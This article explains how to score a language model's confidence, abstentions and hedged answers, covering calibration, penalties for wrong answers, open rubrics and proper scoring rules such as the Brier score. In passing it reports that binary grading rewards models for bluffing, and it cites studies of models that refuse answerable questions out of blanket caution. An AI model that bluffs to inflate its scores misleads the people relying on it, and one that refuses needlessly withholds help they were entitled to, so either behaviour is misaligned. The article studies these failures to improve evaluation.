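# Can Scoring Reward a Language Model for Appropriate Doubt? Calibration, Abstention and Hedged Answers When Evidence Is Incomplete or Misleading

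## What does it mean to score a model's uncertainty?

Language models answer almost any question, even when the information they have does not settle it. Researchers who study uncertainty in these models test whether a model can estimate how likely its answer is to be right, and whether its reply conveys that estimate to the user. Developers score the replies to compare models and sometimes to train them. But most tests list only one correct answer per question, so it is not obvious how to score a reply that expresses doubt.

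Take an assistant in a food-ordering app (all the figures in this example are invented). Its record of one user consists of two orders, both for vegetarian dishes, and someone asks it whether the user is vegetarian. Among users with such a record, 60% are. The assistant might reply in any of these ways:

- "Yes."
- "60% likely."
- "Probably, but I can't be sure."
- "I don't know."

A careful person would accept "60% likely" because it conveys everything the record supports. "Probably, but I can't be sure" is vaguer but also acceptable. "I don't know" is honest, and it may be enough for someone about to cook the user's dinner, who can ask. But it leaves out that "yes" is more likely than "no". A careful person would reject a flat "yes", which will be wrong for four users in ten and doesn't warn the reader that it might be.

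Suppose this question appears in a test whose author has found out whether the user is vegetarian and recorded "yes" or "no" as the gold label, the answer that the test counts as correct. A match earns one point and anything else earns nothing. A flat "yes" then earns 0.6 points per user on average, "I don't know" always earns zero, and the score for "Probably, but I can't be sure" depends on the marker. Penalties for wrong answers can change that order. Without them, the test rewards a flat "yes", which a careful person would not give as an answer.

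### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Confidence is the probability a model gives that its answer is correct. "60% likely" states that probability, while a bare "Yes" reads as near certainty. Here, the bare "Yes" is overcommitment, which means answering with more confidence than the evidence supports. It is still overcommitment if the user turns out to be vegetarian, because the outcome doesn't make two orders stronger evidence.

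A model can also overcommit implicitly. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses the term "epistemic overreach" for a reply that rests on an unflagged assumption about the user's preference. For example, an assistant that responds to a request for dinner ideas with only meatless restaurants, and doesn't explain why, has assumed that the user avoids meat. Models also tend to favour an answer because it is their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models gave some wrong answers near-zero confidence when a user proposed them, but up to 60% when the answers were presented as the model's own.

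A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is correct. Suppose the assistant says "60% likely" when judging whether each of a thousand users with two vegetarian orders is vegetarian. If 600 of them are, its confidence is calibrated. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formal definition, P(C = 1 | s = p) = p, where s is the confidence and C = 1 when the answer is correct. The definition applies to many replies taken together. A single "60% likely" cannot show good or bad calibration, because one user either is vegetarian or isn't.

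Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and a model can be calibrated without having any. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns 0.6 confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time, which has perfect calibration but no discrimination.

Suppose the assistant reads further into the thousand records. Half of the users went on to order forty more meals without meat, and 90% of them are vegetarian. The other half also order chicken sometimes, perhaps for their families, and 30% of them are vegetarian. If the assistant keeps saying "60% likely" about everyone, it is still calibrated, because 60% of all the users are vegetarian. It would also be calibrated, and much more useful, if it said 90% for the users with meatless records and 30%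 for the rest.

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses a pair of toy predictions to point out that the reverse failure is also possible. An assistant that gave every vegetarian a 99% chance of being vegetarian, and everyone else a 95% chance, would separate the two groups perfectly but badly misstate the odds.

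A model that discriminates weakly between its right and wrong answers must withhold many right ones to avoid errors. A common measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Yona and colleagues found values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 in earlier studies of factual questions. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and a 25% error rate. To cut its errors to 5% by abstaining when unsure, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. Newer models may discriminate better than the ones in those studies, some of which tested GPT-4, but good calibration alone would not prevent the loss of right answers.

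### Declining and hedging

Abstention means declining to give an answer, for example by saying "I don't know". A hedged answer gives one but qualifies it, offers several options, or makes it conditional ("vegetarian, unless someone else uses the account"). Researchers draw the line between the two differently. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of work on abstention by Wen, Yao and colleagues, treats abstention as a matter of degree and counts "I don't know" followed by a guess as partial abstention. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which tests models on physics questions about videos, instructs its automated judge to count a hedged reply as an answer if it still commits to one. This rule seems the more natural reading, because a reply such as "Probably, but I can't be sure" does give an answer.

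The argument for hedging is that it keeps information that abstention discards. If the assistant abstains for all 1,000 users who have two vegetarian orders, it avoids 400 wrong answers but loses 600 right ones. Yona and colleagues make this argument about any group of answers in which a model has 60% confidence, and propose that the model give them all, with a qualification that matches that confidence.

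Matching confidence to accuracy is harder in words than in numbers. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) compiled averages from studies of human readers, in which "somewhat likely" corresponds to about 0.59 and "very likely" to about 0.85. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) notes in its review of older research that individuals stray widely from such averages. The words still carry information. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), one model's claims from memory were right 80% of the time when it wrote that it was confident or certain, 42% when it wrote "I believe" or "likely", and 28% when it wrote "not sure" or "possibly". Two thirds of its answers contained no such word. Grading a qualified reply against a plain "yes" or "no" is a separate problem.

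### How to obtain a model's confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's uncertainty is to ask it for a number. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the model sees the question and its own full response, then rates its confidence in that response from 0 to 100.

Researchers can also ask a model the same question many times and count how often its replies agree. If seven replies in ten are "yes", its confidence in "yes" is 0.7. Or they can use the probability the model assigns to a particular reply. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) introduced a well-known version of this, in which the model proposes an answer and then judges whether it is true. The probability it assigns to "True" is its confidence. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) measures confidence before the model proposes an answer, using the probability that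 it chooses to answer now rather than seek more information.

These do not all measure the same thing. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) asked five small Qwen2.5 models to express confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing with points at stake. The rank correlations between formats ran from −0.07 to 0.25, where 1 would mean the same ordering of questions. Almost nine in ten of the numbers were 90 or higher, but in about a quarter of those cases the same model passed when a wrong answer would lose it points.

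Ghosh and colleagues also compared the verbal labels, converted to probabilities, with agreement among ten samples. The labels had lower calibration error (0.037 against 0.070), but agreement was about twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. The labels kept their error low by staying near the model's average success rate. These are small, older models, so the exact gaps may not hold for current ones.

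Agreement also has a weakness, as the vegetarian question shows. A model may answer "yes" ten times in ten for records of this kind, but that measures only how steady its answers are, not how much two orders prove. Yang and colleagues point out that a probability may concern one particular reply or the model's chance of answering the question correctly over many attempts. The two can differ widely because a model's replies vary between attempts, so test designers have to decide which one to score.

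### Three faults of evidence

The 60% in the example reflects the state of the evidence, which can fall short in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) distinguishes the amount of evidence from the direction in which it points. It also notes that evidence can be balanced because there is too little of it or because different pieces favour different conclusions. For a conversation history, it helps to distinguish too little evidence, weak evidence, and evidence that conflicts or points to a falsehood.

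An assistant has too little evidence about a user who signed up this morning and has no orders, because it has only what it knows about people in general. How much evidence is enough depends partly on the model. Li and colleagues measure the sufficiency of evidence by how often a given model answers correctly from it, so the same history can be enough for one model and not for another. For example, an assistant that knows both dishes came from a restaurant with no meat on its menu has reason to infer less from the two orders than an assistant that doesn't. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, more history helped the agents infer what users liked but did not help them recognise what remained unresolved.

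Weak evidence is relevant and accurate, and it points toward the right answer but isn't enough to establish it. The two vegetarian orders are one example. Another is a passage in *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026), which mentions that the drug lovastatin treats hyperlipidemia when the question asks for the specific disease, familial hyperlipidemia. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters abstained 13.8 percentage points less often when passages named only the broader family of diseases than when passages named neither the disease nor its family. About half of the extra answers were wrong.

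A user's record might also hold two vegetarian orders and a steak, which gives the assistant a visible reason for doubt. Or it might hold only the two vegetarian orders, both placed by a flatmate from the user's account, which look exactly like good evidence. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) created misleading evidence by taking a passage that answered a question and replacing the correct name with a wrong one. Three small models, instructed to abstain when the context was insufficient, answered at most 3% of questions when the evidence was missing but 41.6% when it was misleading, mostly by repeating the wrong name.

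A single probability may not show whether the evidence is scarce or mixed. A model might give a 60% chance that a customer's next order will be vegetarian, both for a newcomer with two vegetarian orders and for a regular with forty mixed ones. One more order should change the newcomer's estimate a good deal and the regular's hardly at all, but a score based only on the stated probability treats the two answers the same.

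### Justified doubt and blanket caution

If the assistant says "Probably, but I can't be sure" about the user with two orders, that reply alone doesn't show whether it deserves credit. An assistant that had weighed the record would write it, but so would one that hedges every answer. They would differ on a user who wrote last week, "I've been vegetarian since 2011." The assistant that follows the evidence would now say yes, while the one that always hedges would still say it can't be sure. Yona and colleagues make the general point that uniform hedging gives the reader no signal, even when the amount of hedging matches the overall error rate.

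A high rate of "I don't know" is poor evidence that a model recognises the limits of its information, because models can be overcautious. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding an "Unknown" option to true-or-false questions made models abstain on a large scale, including on questions they could answer correctly. Wen and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning models to decline had a similar effect, leading them to refuse questions they should have answered.

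Telling the two apart requires asking the same question with different evidence. Li and colleagues use the term "evidence state" for a question paired with a particular set of available evidence. They require confidence to rise and fall with the chance of a correct answer across evidence states.

A single scoring rule has to reward doubt when it is warranted but not when the evidence is sufficient. Suppose a model is asked whether users are vegetarian. For users with two vegetarian orders, "60% likely" should score higher on average than "Yes". For the user who has been vegetarian since 2011, "Yes" should score higher than any hedge or abstention. Marking only for accuracy gives "Yes" too much credit when the evidence is thin, while a fixed bonus for cautious wording would reward needless doubt when the evidence is clear. Proper scoring rules, under which an honest probability has the best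 expected score, are the standard attempt to meet both requirements. Even they work only on average, because the gold label for any one user is "yes" or "no", never "60%". "Yes" will look like the better reply for each user who is vegetarian, so the advantage of "60% likely" has to come from the four in ten who are not.

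## When does "I don't know" earn more than a guess?

"I don't know" never earns more than a guess under binary grading, which gives one point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved that this holds whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. Their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature*, and most of them worked at OpenAI.

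The proof assumes a finite list of plausible replies, at least one of which is right. A right reply scores one point, and a wrong reply or an abstention scores zero. The model is given these rules but not the right reply. Since at least one reply is right, the replies' chances of being right add up to at least 1, so at least one of them has a chance above zero. That chance is also the reply's expected score, so giving that reply has a higher expected score than abstaining.

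For the user with two vegetarian orders, even the less likely answer, "no", has a higher expected score (0.4) than "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of an earlier version of the paper, uses the more extreme example of an unknown birthday. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing still has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

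Binary grading rewards a model for knowing which answer is more likely, but not for knowing how much more likely it is. A model should answer "yes" without hedging whether it is 51% or 99% confident. More evidence improves the score only when it changes which answer the model picks.

The same incentive favours false precision. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of the *Nature* paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare the models to students who bluff "September 30" when they could honestly write only "Sometime in autumn". They add that a search tool doesn't remove the problem, because guessing is still the best policy when the search finds nothing conclusive.

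Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost everything and got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Subtracting a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the order. In an earlier test that OpenAI reported, the gap in accuracy was narrower (24% against 22%) but the gap in errors was about as wide.

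*Measuring short-form factuality* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a test that sorts replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. It describes an ideal model as one that gets as many questions right as possible and doesn't attempt those where it isn't confident. Even so, accuracy is often used as the headline figure.

### How common is binary grading?

Kalai and colleagues examined four influential leaderboards as they stood in mid-2025 and the ten tests behind them. Nine of the ten tests use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know". These nine include graduate-level multiple-choice questions (GPQA), competition mathematics (MATH), software repair (SWE-bench) and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions.

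The exception is WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while one that is fair but has some issues, such as factual errors or hallucinations, gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" seems to fit the first description, so it may score below an answer that contains made-up facts. This is an inference from the wording of the scale, and in practice a judge might score an honest abstention more generously. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that model judges sometimes accept long wrong answers to mathematical problems, which further rewards bluffing.

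The ten tests are a selection, and one of the four leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. Some tests outside the selection credit abstention. In one question from the Bias Benchmark for QA, for example, a Christian and a Muslim run from a bombing, and the model has to say who planted the bomb. The gold label is that nobody can tell, so abstention earns the point and the proof above doesn't apply. But this only works when the test's author is sure that the evidence favours neither answer. Two vegetarian orders do favour "yes", and a gold label of "unknown" would give the assistant no credit for recognising that.

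It is harder to tell how much these scores shape the models. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms partly by benchmark results, so they will be reluctant to adopt a technique that reduces errors but also lowers accuracy. That is plausible, but a review of grading schemes can't measure it. OpenAI's release of GPT-5-mini, which was slightly less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, is some evidence that developers also look beyond accuracy.

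### A penalty for wrong answers

The usual remedy is to make a wrong answer cost more than an abstention. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − L(1 − p).

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Rearranging gives p(1 + L) > L, or

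p > L/(1 + L) = t.

The threshold t is the probability of being correct above which answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A test designer who starts with a threshold can calculate the penalty as L = t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 0.75, the preprint mistakenly gives a penalty of 2, while the formula and the *Nature* paper both give 3.

The table applies the rule to two users. One placed the two vegetarian orders, so "yes" is 60% likely to be right. The other wrote "I've been vegetarian since 2011", which we assume makes "yes" 99% likely to be right.

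| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score of "yes" at 60% | Expected score of "yes" at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | 0.96 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | 0.90 |

At L = 1 the assistant should still say "yes" about the user with two orders, and at L = 3 it should abstain. The switch comes at L = 1.5, where the threshold is exactly 0.6. The assistant should say "yes" about the user who wrote the message at every penalty in the table.

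The penalty therefore does part of what a good score has to do, because abstaining raises the score here only when the evidence is thin. On a test at L = 3 with equal numbers of both kinds of user, an assistant that says "yes" to everyone averages 0.18 points per question, and one that always abstains averages zero. An assistant that abstains on the two orders and answers when it has the message averages 0.48.

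Awarding points for abstention gives the same result. Here a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. At t = 0.75, "yes" about the user with two orders has an expected score of 0.6, while "I don't know" earns a certain 0.75. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t converts this scale to the penalty scale. A right answer stays at 1, an abstention becomes 0 and a wrong answer becomes −t/(1 − t), which is −L. The expected score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.75)/0.25 = −0.6, as in the table.

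The two scales always rank replies in the same order, so the choice between them is a matter of presentation. Kalai and colleagues prefer the reward because it is easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, a model should guess when it is more than 75% sure. The penalty scale makes poor results easier to spot, because a model that does worse than it would by always abstaining gets a negative score. On the reward scale, the same model might get 0.7, which looks respectable.

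### Earlier uses of the rule

Exams for people have long used penalties of this kind. The preprint lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams, the AMC mathematics competitions in the United States, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE. These exams either subtract marks for wrong answers or, equivalently, give some credit for blanks, and the instructions to candidates include the scoring rule.

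A small penalty may only cancel out blind guessing. On a question with k options, a blind guess is right with probability 1/k, so a penalty of 1/(k − 1) makes it worth zero on average. With five options, that penalty is a quarter of a point, and a candidate who can rule out even one option should still guess. On a yes-or-no question, the more likely answer has at least a 50% chance of being right, so the penalty has to exceed 1 before abstaining can be the better choice. A designer therefore needs a harsher penalty to get the assistant to admit doubt on a yes-or-no question about vegetarians than on a question that asks for a birthday.

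The theory comes from pattern recognition. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. Chow's rule is to reject an input when the probability of its most likely class falls below a cut-off, which depends on the relative penalties for an error and a rejection. No other rule rejects fewer inputs at the same error rate. The threshold for language models is the same rule, with "I don't know" as the rejection.

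Chow assumed that the system knows the true probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a later study of remote-sensing image classification, shows that his rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. An assistant that is overconfident when it leans towards "yes" but not when it leans towards "no" would do better with a higher confidence threshold for answering "yes".

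Miscalibration can lose a model points when wrong answers are penalized. Suppose the assistant estimates that 90% of users with two vegetarian orders are vegetarian, when the true figure is 60%. At L = 3 it will answer "yes", because its estimate implies an average gain of 0.6 points per user, but it will lose an average of 0.6. An assistant that estimates 70% is also wrong, but it abstains at L = 3 and loses nothing. A single penalty therefore tests only whether the model's confidence is on the right side of one threshold.

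### Telling the model the rule

If test designers apply a penalty without telling the model, the model can't tell whether to answer or abstain. A model that is 60% sure, for example, should answer at L = 1 and abstain at L = 3. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues compare hiding the penalty to giving students an exam without specifying the penalty for errors. They argue that a test with a hidden threshold favours whichever model happens to have the matching level of caution, and that no model is best at every threshold unless it is always right.

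Kalai and colleagues propose the open rubric, a question that comes with an explanation of how right answers, wrong answers and abstentions will be scored. The explanation might be that a wrong answer loses one point, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. For an ordinary accuracy test, it would be that only right answers count and the model should make its best guess. They want these explanations added to the tests that developers already use, since specialised hallucination tests rarely make it onto the main leaderboards.

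Asking the same question at different thresholds can reveal more than a single score. If the assistant answers at t = 0.5 and abstains at t = 0.75, it acts as though its confidence is between the two, which fits the 60% that the record supports. The preprint uses the term "behavioral calibration" for answering when confidence is above each stated threshold and abstaining when it is below. A tester can check for this by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model to state a probability.

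### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues then asked whether different scoring rules would favour a simple method of reducing errors, called a consistency check. The model answers a question twice, independently, and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if they don't, it abstains. The researchers tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026, using default settings.

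The closed-rubric prompt contained only the question, while the open-rubric prompt also stated the reward for abstaining, with t set to 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9 (penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9). The table gives average scores at penalties of 0 and 1, first for the model alone and then with the check. At L = 0, the score is accuracy.

| Model | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
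| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy under the closed rubric and raised every other score, and all sixteen changes were statistically significant. The two closed columns score the same replies, so the difference between them is the share of wrong answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check cut wrong answers from 28% to 9% but also cut right answers from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

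The check also improved the closed scores at L = 1, so the penalty alone made the check worthwhile. Stating the rule helped even without a check. It raised GPT-5's score at L = 1 from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, so both models adjusted at least somewhat to the stakes.

Abstaining has no benefit at L = 0, so Kalai and colleagues changed the procedure there and had the model pick the better of its two answers. The gain of one or two points at L = 0 under the open rubric therefore comes from having a second answer to choose from. It still shows that a developer could adopt a method of this kind without losing accuracy, provided the system is told when to guess.

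The open rubric also separated knowledge from willingness to guess. Under the closed rubric, Claude Opus 4.5 was 12 points less accurate than GPT-5, but it left about a third of the questions unanswered. When the instructions told both models to guess, the gap shrank to 4 points.

The same thing happened with the two smaller models. When told to make its best guess, GPT-5-mini abstained on only 1.5% of questions and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. Compared with the closed rubric, its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9, so fewer than one in ten of the extra answers was right. By that measure, its earlier caution was mostly well placed, though it had looked like ignorance in the accuracy score.

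Without the check, all four of the larger models scored below zero at the higher penalties, L = 3 and L = 9. Answering "I don't know" all 4,326 times would have scored higher. A negative score at L = 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right. A model that judged its chances well and followed the instruction would have answered only when it was more than 75% sure, and would have scored above zero.

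The models took the rubric into account to some extent, since they abstained more as the threshold rose in all cases but one. They may have overestimated their chances of being right, or they may have had reasonable estimates and failed to act on them. The score can't distinguish between these possibilities, though later experiments on whether models obey a stated threshold are relevant. Ghosh and colleagues' tests of small Qwen models give some reason to take the second possibility seriously, because the models' stated confidence often disagreed with their decisions to answer or pass.

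Error rates on SimpleQA are also probably higher than in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that most questions had to induce hallucinations in GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 to enter the set. Some of the gold labels may be wrong too. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* describes a later version in which Google removed near-duplicate questions and made the labels more accurate. Wrong labels matter more as the penalty grows. At L = 9, a wrong label turns a right answer's +1 into −9, so wrong labels on 1% of questions would take 0.1 off the average score of a model that answered everything correctly.

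Newer models have replaced all six models in these tests, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. The case for penalties depends mainly on the arithmetic, which is the same for any model.

### Limits of a stated penalty

Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. Someone who asks whether a user is vegetarian doesn't add that a wrong answer loses three points. A model could therefore do well with open rubrics and still choose badly when it has to work out the stakes for itself. Closed rubrics are more like ordinary use. If the designers chose a suitable penalty for each question and kept it hidden, these rubrics could even test whether a model can judge how serious an error would be.

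This objection seems right about conversations with the public, but it is weaker when a company deploys the model for a fixed purpose. The preprint suggests putting the threshold in the system message, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The food-ordering company could set one there, and an open rubric would then realistically test whether the assistant follows it.

Choosing the penalty for a wrong answer is difficult even for OpenAI. Its published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but any penalty greater than zero fits that ranking. The right penalty depends on how much harm the error would do. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator, and point out that overstating the limit is worse than a small mistake in helping a student study.

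Two wrong answers to the same question can also do different amounts of harm. Suppose someone is cooking for the user with two vegetarian orders. A wrong "yes" means an unnecessary meatless dinner and might lose half a point, while a wrong "no" puts meat in front of a vegetarian and might lose nine. If the chance that the user is vegetarian is 0.6, "yes" has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, and "no" has 0.4 − 0.6 × 9 = −5. The cook is better off with "yes" than with "I don't know", although under a single penalty of 3 for any wrong answer, the assistant would have scored better by abstaining. An open rubric could state both penalties, but its instructions would be more complicated.

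Kalai and colleagues defend explicit thresholds, even somewhat arbitrary ones, because everyone can at least agree on how to mark the replies. That is a reasonable defence of a benchmark, but it doesn't mean that a high score at L = 3 is evidence that a model is suitably cautious for cooks.

Lastly, the preprint concedes that grading answers as right, wrong or "I don't know" is a "false trichotomy", though it still prefers these three grades to right and wrong alone. Real replies can also leave out doubtful details or ask a question back. In one of the preprint's examples, a user asks about phones and means land lines, but the model answers about cellphones. Nothing in the prompt shows that the answer is wrong, and asking which kind of phone the user meant would earn no more than "I don't know".

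Hedged answers have the same problem. At L = 3, a marker who treats "60% likely" as a "yes" gives it an expected score of −0.6, the same as the flat "yes" that a careful person would reject. A marker who treats it as an abstention gives it zero, the same as "I don't know". Either way, the assistant scores the same whether it says 60%, which the record supports, or 70%.

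## Which scores make an honest probability the best one to report?

A score must depend on the stated probability if "60% likely" and "70% likely" are to be scored differently. The usual approach treats the reply as a forecast, like a 60% chance of rain, and calculates a loss from the stated probability and the outcome.

Some losses of this kind do not favour honesty. One is the absolute loss, which *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a teaching note, lists with two better-known losses described below. It is the distance between the reported probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a vegetarian user and 0 for anyone else. For users with two vegetarian orders, reporting the honest 60% gives an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while reporting 100% gives 0.4. The assistant therefore minimises its expected loss by claiming certainty whenever it thinks one answer is more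 likely than the other.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (technical report 2005, journal article 2007), Gneiting and Raftery write that such rules encourage forecasters to make careful and honest assessments.

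Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because every report above 50% counts as the same "yes".

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q, the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

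Only the first term on the right depends on the reported probability. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The second term is the loss that remains because the evidence doesn't settle the question.

The logarithmic loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Its expected value is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), whose slope in q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)). The expected loss therefore falls until q reaches p and rises afterwards, so this rule is strictly proper too.

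The table gives both losses for users with two vegetarian orders, of whom 60% are vegetarian.

| Stated chance of "yes" | Brier loss if vegetarian | Brier loss if not | Expected Brier loss | Expected logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.673 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.696 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.3625 | 1.229 |

"60%" has the lowest expected loss under both rules, but it beats "50%", which ignores the two orders, by only 0.01 on the Brier score. The difference for any one user is much larger, with "60%" doing better by 0.09 if the user is vegetarian and worse by 0.11 if not. A test would therefore need nearly 400 such users for the expected advantage to be twice its standard error. The logarithmic loss doesn't help, because it doubles both the gap and the noise.

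With the Brier score, about 30 users would be enough to distinguish an assistant that answers "60%" from one that answers "95%". Both rules therefore need far fewer users to detect overcommitment than to reward a model for noticing which way weak evidence points. That is reasonable if false confidence is the main worry. But on a short test of sparse histories, an assistant that always answers "50%" could easily score as well as one that reads the histories properly.

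An honest probability can still score badly if the belief behind it is wrong. An assistant that believes 90% of these users are vegetarian should report 90%, but if only 60% are, its average Brier loss will be 0.33 instead of the 0.09 it expects.

The two losses differ most when a model is confident and wrong. The Brier loss can't exceed 1. The logarithmic loss is 4.6 for a wrong answer at 99% confidence, 6.9 at 99.9% and infinite at 100%, so a single error or wrong gold label can ruin the result of a whole test.

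The logarithmic loss has the advantage of depending only on the probability given to the right answer. The Brier score adds up the squared errors for all the options, so when there are three or more, it also depends on how a forecaster divides the remaining probability. If option A is right, a forecaster who gave A and B 50% each gets a Brier loss of 0.50, while one who gave A 48%, and B and C 26% each, gets a lower loss of 0.41. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, found that quadratic scores, which include the Brier score, rank forecasters poorly relative to the logarithmic score. The Brier score still seems the safer default for language models, which often claim certainty and are sometimes scored against wrong gold labels.

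### Averaging over every threshold

An assistant can state its confidence instead of deciding whether to answer or abstain. If it reports confidence s, a reader who needs the answer to have more than probability t of being correct can use it when s is above t and otherwise treat the reply as "I don't know".

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and an abstention earns nothing. This is the earlier scale that awarded t points for abstaining, with t subtracted from every score. Now let a tester average the result over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The answer counts only at thresholds below s, so the average is

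- s − s²/2 if the answer is right (the integral of 1 − t from 0 to s)
- −s²/2 if it is wrong (the integral of −t from 0 to s).

Both equal half a point for a right answer minus half the Brier loss. A right answer, for example, scores ½ − ½(1 − s)² = s − s²/2. The half point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the confidence that minimizes the Brier loss also maximizes this average.

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), as in the open rubrics, the same calculation gives s when the answer is right and s + ln(1 − s) when it is wrong. The choice between these scales affects only presentation at any one threshold, but it changes the average because the penalty scale multiplies the stakes at threshold t by 1/(1 − t). A threshold of 0.9 then counts ten times as much as one near zero.

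Mark Schervish proved in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) that, under mild conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no outcome is a weighted average over thresholds, and every such average is proper.

*Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a short proof for smooth scores. Let a₁ be the score when the answer is right and a₀ the score when it is wrong. If honesty is best for a forecaster who believes t, the expected score must have zero slope there:

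t·a₁′(t) + (1 − t)·a₀′(t) = 0.

It follows that a₁′(t)/(1 − t) = −a₀′(t)/t, and m(t) denotes this common value. As the stated confidence rises past t, the score for a right answer rises at the rate (1 − t)·m(t) and the score for a wrong one falls at the rate t·m(t). These rates are the stakes of answering at threshold t, multiplied by the weight m(t).

A score is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds carries some weight. A test with a single penalty puts all its weight on one threshold, so it is proper but not strictly proper. The table compares the weights of three strictly proper scores.

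| Score | Weight m(t) | At t = 0.1 | At t = 0.5 | At t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the Brier score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average on the penalty scale | 1/(1 − t) | 1.1 | 2 | 10 |
| Logarithmic score | 1/(t(1 − t)) | 11.1 | 4 | 11.1 |

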